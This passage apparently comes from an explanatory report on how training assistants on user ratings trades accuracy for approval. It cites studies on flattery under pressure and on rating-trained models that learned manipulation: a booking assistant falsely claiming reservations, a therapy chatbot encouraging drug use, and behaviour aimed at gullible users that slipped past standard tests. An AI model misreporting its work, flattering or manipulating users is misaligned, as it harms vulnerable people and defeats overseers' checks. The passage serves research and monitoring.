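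Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most flattering one. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

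People gave lower ratings to the version that was more reliable under pressure, even though the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. Its tone may explain part of this, since the instructions also affected how readily it disagreed. The most flattering version didn't score significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. Training on these ratings would therefore push a developer away from the most accurate version, but not necessarily towards extreme flattery.

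Smaller studies have found similar gaps. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people who gave more likes to an AI's writing prompts also reported a more pleasant experience, but the likes were not significantly linked to short-term changes in well-being. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers who tried an AI peer reviewer found it less helpful the more critical it was. They also judged its list of weaknesses the least accurate part of the review, so their dislike may have been partly justified.

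Training on ratings can also teach a model to manipulate people. Researchers demonstrated this by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that it had made a reservation even though its booking tool always failed, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use when users wanted that encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language mostly failed to detect the change, and using a second model to filter out harmful training examples helped only some of the time.

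A random sample can miss this kind of harm too. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the assistant manipulates them in a tenth of their conversations, a sample of 200 conversations has a 67% chance of containing no examples. An operator who trains on user ratings should therefore take extra samples from conversations where bad advice would do the most damage, such as those about health, money or distress. The operator of the office assistant can compare each draft's rating with what happened after it was sent, such as whether the recipient had to write back because the reply was wrong. If drafts with higher ratings cause more of these problems, collecting more ratings will make the assistant get worse faster.
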